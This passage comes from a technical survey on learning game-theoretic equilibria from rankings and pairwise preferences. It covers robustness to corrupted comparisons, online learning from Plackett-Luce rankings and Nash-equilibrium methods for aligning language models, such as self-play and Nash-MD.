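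where $\Theta_i$ is agent $i$'s confidence set and $u_{\theta_i}$ the payoff that $\theta_i$ implies. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so this is a convex problem in $p$, and standard methods can solve it when there are few enough joint actions to list. A covered Nash equilibrium or a covered CCE can serve as the comparison, which restores the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate. The same minimisation over product policies is not convex, so the CCE target does bring a computational advantage here.

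The question remains open for problems with several steps. The two-step example in the previous section showed that solving states one at a time can fail under unilateral coverage even with clean data, and no published work appears to fix this for corrupted comparisons.

### Open questions about the rate and practice

Nika and colleagues have not implemented their algorithms. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations of the single-agent version in a large grid world with linear rewards. So nobody has measured how much corruption these methods tolerate in a game, or whether trimming works better than ordinary logistic regression on realistic preference data.

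It is also unknown whether the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate is the best possible under unilateral coverage. The known lower bounds are linear in $\varepsilon$ and apply under uniform coverage, so a better algorithm might achieve a linear rate, or a stronger attack might show that no algorithm can. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies a single agent whose rewards depend on only $s$ of many features, and its bound is proportional to $s\sqrt\varepsilon$ even under uniform coverage. The improvement it proposes, to $\sqrt{s\varepsilon}$, would reduce the dependence on $s$ but leave the exponent of $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

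## Learning from rankings while the agents play

Offline learners need a stored dataset, and V-learning needs a numerical reward at every step. Some agents have neither. A ride-sharing platform, for example, can ask drivers and passengers to rank the matches it proposes, but few could score each match reliably. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that play a one-step game repeatedly and learn only from such rankings. If every agent keeps its regret low, the average of their joint play approaches a CCE. Whether an agent can do so depends mainly on what the rankings are based on and how noisy they are.

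### Current and average payoffs

In each round $t$, every action $a$ has a payoff $u^t(a)$ between −1 and 1 against the other agents' current policies. A ranking can reflect these current payoffs, as when a customer arrives, ranks the options and leaves. It can also reflect each action's average payoff so far, as when a long-standing customer judges from memory.

In the full-information setting, the ranking covers all the agent's actions. In the bandit setting, the agent draws $K$ actions from its policy, receives a ranking of only those actions, and earns their average payoff. An action's average payoff across rounds then includes only the rounds in which the agent drew it.

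Liu and colleagues generate the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. It fills the ranking from the top, and each remaining action has a chance of coming next proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. The probability of the ranking $a_1, \dots, a_K$ is therefore

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(a_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(a_j)/\tau}},$$

where $r(a)$ is the current or average payoff and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the learner knows. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with payoff differences divided by $\tau$. An action that is better by 0.1 ranks first 73% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 52% of the time at $\tau = 1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the better action always ranks first.

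### Why rankings of current payoffs are not enough

Suppose agent 2 yields six times and dares four times in ten rounds of Chicken, and agent 1 receives noiseless rankings of its current payoffs. In the last row of the table, the payoff for daring against a yielding opponent is 9 instead of 7.

| Agent 1's action | Each of the 6 rounds where agent 2 yields | Each of the 4 rounds where agent 2 dares | Total |
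|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6 | 2 | 44 |
| Dare, original payoffs | 7 | 0 | 42 |
| Dare, changed payoffs | 9 | 0 | 54 |

Daring ranks first in six of the ten rounds under both sets of payoffs. In the original game it wins those rounds by 1 and loses the other four by 2, so yielding is better overall, but with the changed payoffs daring is better. An agent that always yields has no regret in the original game and a regret of 10 in the changed one. If the pattern repeats, its regret in the changed game keeps growing by an average of 1 per round. Barakat proves that the same thing can happen in games with continuous actions.

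In a stored dataset, noise helped with this problem, because larger payoff differences produced more consistent labels. But there each outcome had a fixed payoff. If payoffs change from round to round, the agent sees only one ranking for each set of payoffs, and noise may not help. Liu and colleagues prove this with two actions at $\tau = 0.1$. Action B always pays 0, and action A's payoff is drawn at random in each round:

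| | Payoff of A | Average payoff of A | A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −0.5 with probability 4/13, otherwise 0.15 | −0.05 | 56.8% |
| Case 2 | −0.02 with probability 0.58, otherwise 0.1 | 0.03 | 56.8% |

The rankings have the same distribution in both cases, so any algorithm plays A equally often in both. If it plays A in a share $x$ of the rounds, its expected regret per round is at least $0.05x$ in case 1 and $0.03(1-x)$ in case 2. For any $x$, at least one of these bounds is about 0.019 or more, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 190 in one of the cases. The full-information setting is no easier, since there are no other actions to rank.

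The cause is the curvature of the logistic function. A deficit of 0.5 already reduces A's chance of ranking first to under 1%, so the rankings barely reflect the size of the loss. If the chance of ranking first were a linear function of the payoff difference, the share of rounds in which A came first would give its average advantage. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) describes earlier work that assumes such a linear relation and achieves regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ over $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, up to logarithmic factors.

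### Why rankings of average payoffs can also fail

Average payoffs reflect the size of gains and losses. After the ten rounds of the original Chicken game, a noiseless ranking of average payoffs would correctly put yielding first. But it would not show how large yielding's lead was, or whether that lead was growing or shrinking.

Suppose A's total payoff is 0.5 higher than B's. For three rounds A yields 1 and B yields 0, and for the next four A yields 0 and B yields 1. A's lead becomes 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and finally −0.5. A ranks first until the last of these rounds, so the agent cannot tell when B started to yield more.

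Liu and colleagues build a hard sequence by joining runs like this and swapping the roles of A and B each time. The reversal comes after 0, 1, 3, 7 or more rounds, and the agent cannot tell which run it is in. For any algorithm, at least one of these runs leads to a low payoff. Over a million rounds, the sequence forces an average regret of at least about 0.024. The result applies only to rankings with almost no noise, since the temperature has to be around $10^{-8}$ for a million rounds.

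In the bandit setting, the difficulty begins at higher temperatures. Suppose A pays 0.1 for $T$ rounds and then nothing for $T$ rounds, while B pays nothing and then 0.2. In the final $2T$ rounds, either B pays 1 and A nothing, or A pays 0.4 and B 0.2. An agent that has kept its regret low so far enters the final phase with B ranked first. If A now pays 0.4, its average rises only when the agent tries it, and even $0.11T$ trials are too few to change the ranking. If B pays 1, trying A more often than that causes regret proportional to $T$. For $T$ of a million, the argument requires a temperature below about 0.001. (The paper prints the threshold as $200/(3\log T)$, but its own payoff gap of 0.03 leads to $3/(200\log T)$.)

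### Recovering payoffs from noisy rankings

At moderate temperatures, an agent can estimate the payoffs and pass them to an ordinary regret minimiser such as Hedge. It picks one action as a reference and treats that action's payoff as zero, which is harmless because regret depends only on differences between actions. For every other action, it computes the share $\hat p(a)$ of the last $m$ rankings in which the action stood above the reference, and inverts the logistic function:

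$$\hat u(a) = \tau \log \frac{\hat p(a)}{1 - \hat p(a)}.$$

At $\tau = 1$, an action that beats the reference 73% of the time has an estimated payoff of 1. The formula also works for longer rankings, because under the Plackett-Luce model the chance that one action ranks above another does not depend on which other actions are ranked.

When the rankings cover all $A$ actions, every estimate is accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$ to within

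$$\tau\bigl(e^{1/\tau}+1\bigr)^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(4A/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; \text{(total change in the payoffs during the window)}.$$

The factor in front of the square root is about 14 at $\tau = 1$, 44 at $\tau = 10$ and 49 million at $\tau = 0.1$. It is larger at $\tau = 10$ because very noisy rankings contain little information of any kind, and far larger at $\tau = 0.1$ because rankings with little noise contain almost no information about the size of payoff differences. With ten actions, $\tau = 1$ and constant payoffs, a window of 100,000 rounds brings the error below 0.13 with 99% probability.

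A longer window reduces the noise but includes more outdated rankings. If $P$ is the total change in the payoffs over $T$ rounds, the estimation errors for a window of length $m$ add up to order $T/\sqrt m + mP$. The best window length is about $(T/P)^{2/3}$, which adds $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ to the regret. The average regret therefore goes to zero if $P$ grows more slowly than $T$. In the two-case example above, the payoffs jump in more than 40% of rounds, so $P$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the condition fails. In the bandit setting, the agent must also propose random actions occasionally so that no action goes unranked for long, and the added regret becomes $P^{1/5}T^{4/5}$.

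When rankings compare average payoffs in the full-information setting, the agent needs no assumption about how fast payoffs change, because one more round can move an average over $t$ rounds by at most $2/t$. After a million rounds, the next 10,000 can move the average by only about 0.02, however much individual payoffs change.

Hedge suits this kind of feedback because its policy depends only on each action's total payoff. But after $t$ rounds the total is $t$ times the average, so after a million rounds an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of 10,000 in the total. The agent has to use a very small step size to keep such errors from changing its policy sharply. With the best step size, the regret is of order $T^{5/6}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ when the agent sees its payoffs.

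In the bandit setting, averages are harder to use because the agent has proposed some actions more often than others. It has to estimate each action's recent payoffs by subtracting an earlier total from the latest one. If it has proposed an action a million times and knows the average to within 0.001, the total is uncertain by 1,000, which is an error of 0.1 per proposal over the last 10,000 proposals. The guarantee again requires slowly changing payoffs, with $P$ growing more slowly than $T^{1/3}$. Whether a learner can avoid this requirement at a constant temperature is an open question.

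### From rankings to a CCE

In a repeated game, an agent's payoffs change only because the other agents change their policies. If they all use regret minimisers with small step sizes, the payoffs change slowly, and the condition on $P$ takes care of itself. Every agent then has low regret, and their average joint play is an approximate CCE. Choosing the step size to balance the terms in Liu and colleagues' bounds gives the following rates, without constants and logarithms. (One of their bounds for games omits a division by $T$, which the table restores.)

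| Feedback | Most an agent could gain by deviating | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical payoffs (Hedge) | $T^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| Current payoffs, all actions ranked | $T^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Average payoffs, all actions ranked | $T^{-1/6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Current payoffs, only proposed actions ranked | $T^{-1/6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Average payoffs, only proposed actions ranked | $T^{-1/27}$ | $10^{54}$ |

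The last row shows that learning is possible in principle, but no one could run a game for that long. The results look better in simulations, where Liu and colleagues ran random two-agent games with ten actions per agent for ten million rounds at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. The most an agent could gain by deviating fell over time in every setting, including the one in the last row.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several parameter values for each setting and reported the best. For average payoffs in the bandit setting, the agents revised their payoff estimates at most three times per run, since the shortest interval tried between revisions was three million rounds.

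### Routing prompts to language models

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a single learner, a router that chooses which of a service's language models should answer a user's prompts. The router's actions are the four models, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In each round, the simulation drew a prompt from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and a separate reward model scored the responses. The router proposed $K$ responses, drawing the models from its current policy, and received a ranking based on the models' average scores so far.

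The results are curves of average regret for different temperatures and values of $K$, but there is no table of final values. The curves fall over time, so the router approaches the performance of always using the best single model. It does not learn which model suits which prompt, because regret compares it only with fixed choices.

The theorem for this setting does not cover the experiment, because the scores change with every prompt and $P$ therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The router probably succeeded because prompts drawn at random from one dataset keep each model's average score nearly constant. Harder tests would include a user who moves from creative writing to coding, the paper's own example of changing preferences, and rankings by real people, who may not follow the Plackett-Luce model or have a known temperature.

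### What a Nash guarantee needs

Low regret does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium, and no uncoupled learning rule of the kind Hart and Mas-Colell studied reaches one in every game. Guaranteeing convergence to a Nash equilibrium therefore requires additional structure in the game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the agents' separate average policies to a Nash equilibrium, so the ranking methods above can find one too. If the game also has a pure equilibrium, learning can be much faster, at least with numerical feedback. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025), each agent observes only a noisy payoff for the action it took. With a pure equilibrium, the regret of the paper's method grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, and the agents' current policies converge, not just their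 averages.

Noiseless rankings of average payoffs can also lead to a Nash equilibrium in some games, even though they make low regret impossible against arbitrary payoffs. The top-ranked action is the best response to how the others have played so far. An agent that always chooses it follows a rule called fictitious play, which converges in games including zero-sum games and those where all agents share one payoff.

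In Chicken, fictitious play can find a Nash equilibrium even when the agents' average joint play is not a CCE. Suppose both agents start by yielding and also yield when the two actions are tied. They then always make the same choice, and in the long run they both dare in a third of the rounds. Each agent's frequencies match the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the agents can reach that equilibrium by randomising independently with those frequencies. But their average joint play is not a CCE because they earn 4 each per round on average, crashing whenever they both dare, while an agent that always yielded would have averaged $14/3$.

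In certain potential games, agents can learn to play a Nash equilibrium from comparisons that show which action is better but not by how much. Barakat considers continuous actions, such as a car's speed. In each round, an agent picks a random direction, learns whether a small step forwards or backwards would be better, and moves slightly towards the better side. Suppose a single function ranks each agent's own actions in the same order as that agent does, whatever the others do. Under further smoothness and shape conditions, the agents' actions then converge with probability 1 to the set of pure Nash equilibria. Some comparisons can be wrong, provided that each is correct more than half the time.

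### Other targets and other questions

In *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) also look for pure equilibria, in games where the agents may share constraints. Their method asks each agent which of two decisions it prefers while the other agents' decisions stay fixed. It then fits a surrogate game to the answers by logistic regression and solves that game. Over time, the questions concentrate on unilateral deviations near the estimated equilibrium, so the learner collects much of the data that unilateral coverage requires. The method did well in numerical examples but has no convergence guarantee.

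A coordinator can ask the agents for the magnitudes that rankings leave out. In Fang and colleagues' method, the coordinator proposes a distribution over joint actions and asks each agent how much it could save by committing to an action of its own instead. The average answer shows how close the proposal is to a CCE, and the coordinator adjusts the proposal accordingly. Fang and colleagues call the target a correlated equilibrium and argue that correlated equilibria and CCEs coincide in games with convex costs. Forges and Ray's three-by-three game is a counterexample if mixed strategies count as the actions.

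Rankings alone are also enough to define a mixed equilibrium. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of the other agents' actions as a voter who ranks the agent's own actions, and weights each vote by that combination's probability. A best response is any mixture of the winning actions. An equilibrium exists under several common voting rules, and it stays the same if payoffs change without altering any ranking.

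But the vote ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In Chicken, an agent would dare whenever the other yields more than half the time, so in the mixed equilibrium both dare with probability 1/2. With the original payoffs, either agent could then do better by always yielding. The definition does not remove the computational problem either. Gemp and colleagues show that a simple voting rule can turn a two-player zero-sum game into one that is not zero-sum, so the fast methods for zero-sum games no longer apply.

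Duelling bandits are the older model of learning from comparisons during play, in which the learner picks two actions each round and observes which one wins. Work on this model measures regret differently from Liu and colleagues' work. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* measures it against the action with the highest Borda score, which is the average probability of beating another action chosen at random. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) uses the same benchmark for comparisons among several actions at once.

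Low regret in this sense does not lead to a CCE. In Liu and colleagues' two-case example, A has the higher Borda score in both cases because it ranks first 56.8% of the time. A learner that settled on A would do well by the Borda measure, but in case 1 it would lose 0.05 per round compared with playing B. Even the easier goal is slow to reach, since the best possible regret against the Borda winner is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

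Duelling bandits can still lead to a Nash equilibrium, but of a different game. Ito and colleagues point out that a duelling bandit is a special case of a two-player zero-sum game in which each side picks an action and tries to win the comparison. A mixed Nash equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner, and a learner can find one from the win probabilities alone, without estimating underlying payoffs.

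## Preference games between language models

The game behind duelling bandits can also be used to train a language model. An action is a complete response to a prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a person prefers it to the response of a second copy of the model. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and co-authors with first treating preference learning as such a game. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a preference model $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer $y$. The two copies play the game with this estimate as the payoff, and the target is a Nash equilibrium. Since one copy's win rate is one minus the other's, this is a two-player constant-sum game, and subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes it zero-sum.

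Suppose that 30% of people prefer response B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and that each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. This is a special case of an example by Munos and colleagues. The table shows how often the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| C | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |

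The preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can represent them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first, because A has the highest average win rate. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers A and loses to B 65% of the time. If the first group grew to 36.7% and the other two shrank equally, the same procedure would produce a policy that always answers B.

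At the Nash equilibrium, each copy gives response A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Every response wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture. The change in the population would move the three probabilities by only three to seven percentage points.

Win rates and average rewards can rank policies differently even when a reward function fits the preferences. Suppose one policy's responses always receive a reward of 2, while another's receive 10 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 3, but the first wins 62% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

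### Why the two targets coincide

As shown earlier, the CCE gap of a joint policy in a one-step two-player zero-sum game equals the Nash gap of its marginals, which are the frequencies with which each agent gives each response. A CCE has a gap of at most zero and a Nash gap is never negative, so agents that draw independently from the marginals of any CCE are in a Nash equilibrium. In a preference game, each agent could win half the time by committing to the other's marginal, so neither wins less than half the time under the CCE's signal. Their win rates sum to 1, so each wins exactly half the time.

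MacQueen (2023) proves the same result in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* and extends it to approximate equilibria. If no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the shared signal, then no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating when each independently plays its marginal strategy. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends this bound, with the same factor of 2, to two-player zero-sum games with several steps.

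The joint policies can still differ. Suppose both copies receive a signal to give the same response, drawn with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. Each copy wins half the time and would do no better by committing to any response in advance, so the signal is a CCE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the copies don't randomise independently, or a correlated equilibrium, because a copy told to answer A would do better with B. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) abbreviates the result to "Nash = CE = CCE", which holds for the payoffs and marginals but not for the joint distributions. This difference doesn't matter to a developer who deploys only one copy, because users see only responses drawn from its marginal.

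### Self-play and the average policy

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) finds the equilibrium by training a single copy of the policy. Its method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several responses from the current policy, compares them in pairs and rewards each response according to the share of its comparisons that it wins. A second copy is unnecessary because two copies that start out identical and follow the same learning rule would face the same payoffs in every round and so remain identical.

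When two copies of a model have low regret in self-play, their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because the game is zero-sum, their average policy is also close to a Nash strategy. If the average regret is $r$, no rival beats the average policy in more than $1/2 + r$ of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues state a bound of $2r$ because they add up both sides' gains from deviating.

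In simulated control tasks, self-play needed fewer samples than repeatedly fitting a reward model when a reward explained the preferences. When the preferences formed a cycle, self-play consistently came close to the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model method always ended at a deterministic policy.

The average policy is inconvenient to run with large language models because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their response probabilities. The direct way to run it is to store every past model and pick one at random for each prompt, but Munos and colleagues think this takes too much memory.

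The latest policy is no substitute if the learning rule is plain Hedge. At an equilibrium $\pi^*$ that uses every response, as in the cycle above, each response wins exactly half the time. If $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, its distance from equilibrium therefore changes in that round by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) = \ln\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)} - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

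The average of $\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)$ under $\pi_t$ is $\eta/2$, and the exponential function is convex, so the right side is never negative. The policy circles among A, B and C and moves farther from the equilibrium, even as its average over time approaches the equilibrium.

### KL penalties and the latest policy

In practice, developers usually add a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy $\mu$, normally the model before preference training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a reason for this: a learned preference model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. With penalty strength $\tau$, the copies play for

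$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

Each copy pays for its own departure from the reference and receives what the other pays, so the game remains constant-sum. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Both copies play the same policy there, and it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, in which better responses are more likely but worse ones still have some probability.

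The penalty weakens the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 20% and 20%. At $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are about 50%, 34% and 16%, and a rival that always answers B wins 55% of the time. At $\tau = 0.01$, the probabilities are within about two points of the unpenalised equilibrium.

The penalty also allows the latest policy to converge. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, each round first moves the policy slightly towards the reference and then takes a Hedge step against the result:

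$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)}.$$

In each round, the pull towards the reference multiplies the distance from the penalised equilibrium by $1-\eta\tau$, and the Hedge step adds at most $2\eta^2$. With a suitably decreasing step size, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 8 million at $\tau = 0.01$. The proof covers only policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

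Munos and colleagues tested a neural version on summarising online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. Their best version won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained on a learned reward and 59.2% against one trained by plain self-play. None of the 13 other models beat it, and the closest won 47% of comparisons. This only partly tests whether the model is at equilibrium, because nobody trained a new model specifically to beat it. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with reward-based training depends on the quality of two different learned models, so the experiment does not establish that one approach is better.

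Later methods reach the equilibrium without a permanent penalty. *COMAL* (2024) repeatedly solves the penalised game, using each solution as the next reference. Its latest policy provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that Optimistic Hedge converges too. After an initial phase, the gap from equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The cycle above meets this condition, but a language model's full set of possible responses almost certainly doesn't, because gibberish would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

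*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the latest policy converges only if the updates are conservative. A learner that collects comparisons during training also has to try responses it would otherwise neglect. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that deliberate exploration removes an exponential dependence on the KL penalty from the theory, without a separately trained preference model.

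### More agents with pairwise payoffs

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent represents varied preferences poorly, and let $n$ policies compete. The objective they write down rewards a response for beating the whole group of other responses at once. The update they analyse instead averages pairwise win rates, which corresponds to the payoff

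$$u_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j).$$

This payoff defines a polymatrix game, in which every pair of agents plays a two-player game and each agent adds up its results. If all the agents share one preference model, the two win rates in each pair sum to 1, so the total payoff is always $n/2$. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that the marginals of any CCE in such a game form a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem assumes finitely many actions and a total payoff of zero. A limit on response length makes the number of responses finite, and subtracting 1/2 from each agent's payoff makes the total zero.

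To prove this, let $w_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff under the CCE. If agent $i$ commits to a response, that response is compared with the other agents' responses one at a time, so agent $i$ would earn the same if the others drew independently from their marginals. By the definition of a CCE, no response earns agent $i$ more than $w_i$ against these marginals, so its own marginal does not either. The payoffs sum to $n/2$ both under the CCE and when all agents draw independently, so each agent must earn exactly $w_i$ in both cases, and none can gain by deviating from its marginal. If the CCE is only approximate and each agent could gain up to $\varepsilon$, the same sum shows that the Nash gap of the marginals is at most $n\varepsilon$.

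Cai and colleagues do not consider KL penalties, but the argument still works with them because the penalty is convex, so an averaged policy's penalty is at most the average of the original penalties. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) points out that the sum of the agents' regrets is never negative in these games, as in two-player zero-sum games. Other properties of two-player zero-sum games do not hold in these games. Cai and colleagues give a game in which an agent's payoff differs between equilibria, and another in which agents cannot safely combine their policies from two different equilibria.

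Adding agents does not change what the equilibrium achieves. Cai and Zheng point out that everyone playing the two-player Nash policy is also an equilibrium of the averaged game. Adding up the equilibrium conditions over the agents shows that, at any equilibrium, no response beats the average of their policies more than half the time. If all the agents start with the same policy, Wu and colleagues' update is ordinary self-play.

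The practical version therefore differs from the game in that a single policy trains against a weighted combination of its own frozen earlier versions. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of this training, starting from the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-it. In a second version, three policies train against each other, each with its own reward model. The table compares both versions with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, and INPO, a two-player Nash method. GPT-5-mini was the judge.

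| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| Earlier versions as opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| Three policies: ArmoRM reward | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| Three policies: Skywork reward | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| Three policies: Athene reward | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

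The version with earlier policies as opponents beat INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.08 on MT-Bench. It averaged 48.1 on mathematics and coding tests, compared with 47.1 for INPO, and part of that difference came from one competition problem that INPO did not solve. The published scores have no error bars. The training preferences came from a scalar reward model, so they were transitive, and better treatment of preference cycles cannot explain the improvement. Training against several earlier policies may instead make the updates steadier.

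When each agent has its own reward model, the total payoff is no longer constant, and the marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) may not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose judge 1 always prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, while judge 2 has the opposite preference on every pair. If agent 1 answers B and agent 2 answers A, each wins according to its own judge. Both also win if agent 1 answers A and agent 2 answers C. A coin toss between these two outcomes is a CCE, since both agents always win. If the agents instead choose their answers independently from the same marginals, agent 1 wins 62.5% of the time but could win 75% by always answering A, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no convergence guarantee when agents have separate reward models.

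### Beating several responses at once

A chatbot can also show a user several responses and let the user choose. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. The two-player Nash policy always answers A, so sampling it many times repeats the same response, and 40% of users still prefer a rival that answers B. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that the win rate of a two-player Nash policy can stay arbitrarily close to 50%, however many samples the user sees.

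In one proposed game, $k+1$ agents each give one response, and an agent wins if the user strictly prefers its response to all $k$ others. The game is symmetric, so it has a Nash equilibrium in which every agent plays the same policy $\pi^*$. If a user sees $k$ independent samples from $\pi^*$, at least one of them is as good as any rival's response with probability at least $k/(k+1)$.

To prove this, suppose all $k+1$ agents sample from $\pi^*$. Their responses are interchangeable and at most one can be the user's strict favourite, so each agent wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. A rival that replaces one agent cannot do better, because $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium. The other $k$ samples therefore match or beat the rival with probability at least $1 - 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1)$. No method can guarantee more, because the rival wins with probability $1/(k+1)$ when users choose at random among equally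 good responses.

In the example with $k=2$, the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 0.55. Two samples from this policy match or beat any rival for about 88% of users, compared with 60% for the two-player policy. The 88% figure is above the guaranteed two thirds because an identical response counts as a match.

The policy depends on how many responses the user will see. If a developer trains for $k$ responses but shows only $\ell < k$, the guaranteed win rate falls to $\ell/(k+1)$. A policy trained for four responses guarantees 20% when users see one, whereas the two-player policy guarantees 50%. The results also assume that users, or software choosing for them, reliably pick the best response.

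The theorem on polymatrix games does not apply when $k > 1$, because an agent's payoff now depends on the others' responses jointly, and a CCE need not have Nash marginals. Self-play can still reach the guarantee. Let all $k+1$ agents use the same regret minimiser, with policy $\pi_t$ in round $t$ and average regret $r$. Write $u(y, \pi_t^{\otimes k})$ for the probability that $y$ beats $k$ independent samples from $\pi_t$. Then

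$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(y,\pi_t^{\otimes k}) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(\pi_t,\pi_t^{\otimes k}) + r \le \frac1{k+1} + r.$$

The left side is the rival's win rate against a model that picks one past policy at random and draws $k$ samples from it. This model therefore wins at least $k/(k+1) - r$ of the time, the bound that Cai and Zheng prove. Its samples are correlated because they all come from the same past policy.

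Any CCE is enough, although Cai and Zheng do not state this. At most one agent can win each round, so some agent wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$ under the signal. A rival that takes this agent's place and commits to any one response wins no more often, so the other agents' $k$ responses, drawn together from the signal, give the full guarantee. A developer who shows several responses at once can easily correlate them by generating them from one shared draw.

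Cai and Zheng also show that the win rate of $k$ independent samples is concave in the policy when the user picks the response with the highest utility, which covers fixed rankings and mixtures of Plackett-Luce preferences. With self-play, choosing a new past policy for each response is therefore at least as good as using one for all $k$, so the responses don't need to be correlated. The developer still has to store the past policies.

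The same concavity makes Nash equilibria tractable to compute, which is not true of general games with three or more agents. The contest between $k$ samples and one rival response becomes a two-player zero-sum game that standard methods can solve. If ties are split at random, the optimal policies of this game are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the $(k+1)$-player game. The COMAL procedure converges to one of these equilibria without storing past policies, though Cai and Zheng give no convergence rate. They also prove that any policy at which direct gradient ascent stops is a symmetric equilibrium, but it may never stop. They have not tested any of these methods on language models.

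### Models that learn from one another

The agents in these games choose responses to win comparisons. Models can also influence each other without a designed game, for example when several institutions train on private preference data but observe each other's outputs. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks whose preferences the resulting policies reflect. Agent $v$ has its own preference model $P_v$ and gives weight $a_{vu}$ to agent $u$. In each round it updates its policy $q_v$ to

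$$q_{v,t+1}(y) \propto \mathcal R_{v,t}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta_v}P_v(y\succ\mathcal C_{v,t})\right).$$

The agent incurs a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\mathcal R_{v,t}$, and its responses have to beat those of the challenger policy $\mathcal C_{v,t}$. Each policy can be fixed, or it can be an average of the policies the agent observes. A low temperature $\beta_v$ lets the agent's policy change a lot in one round.

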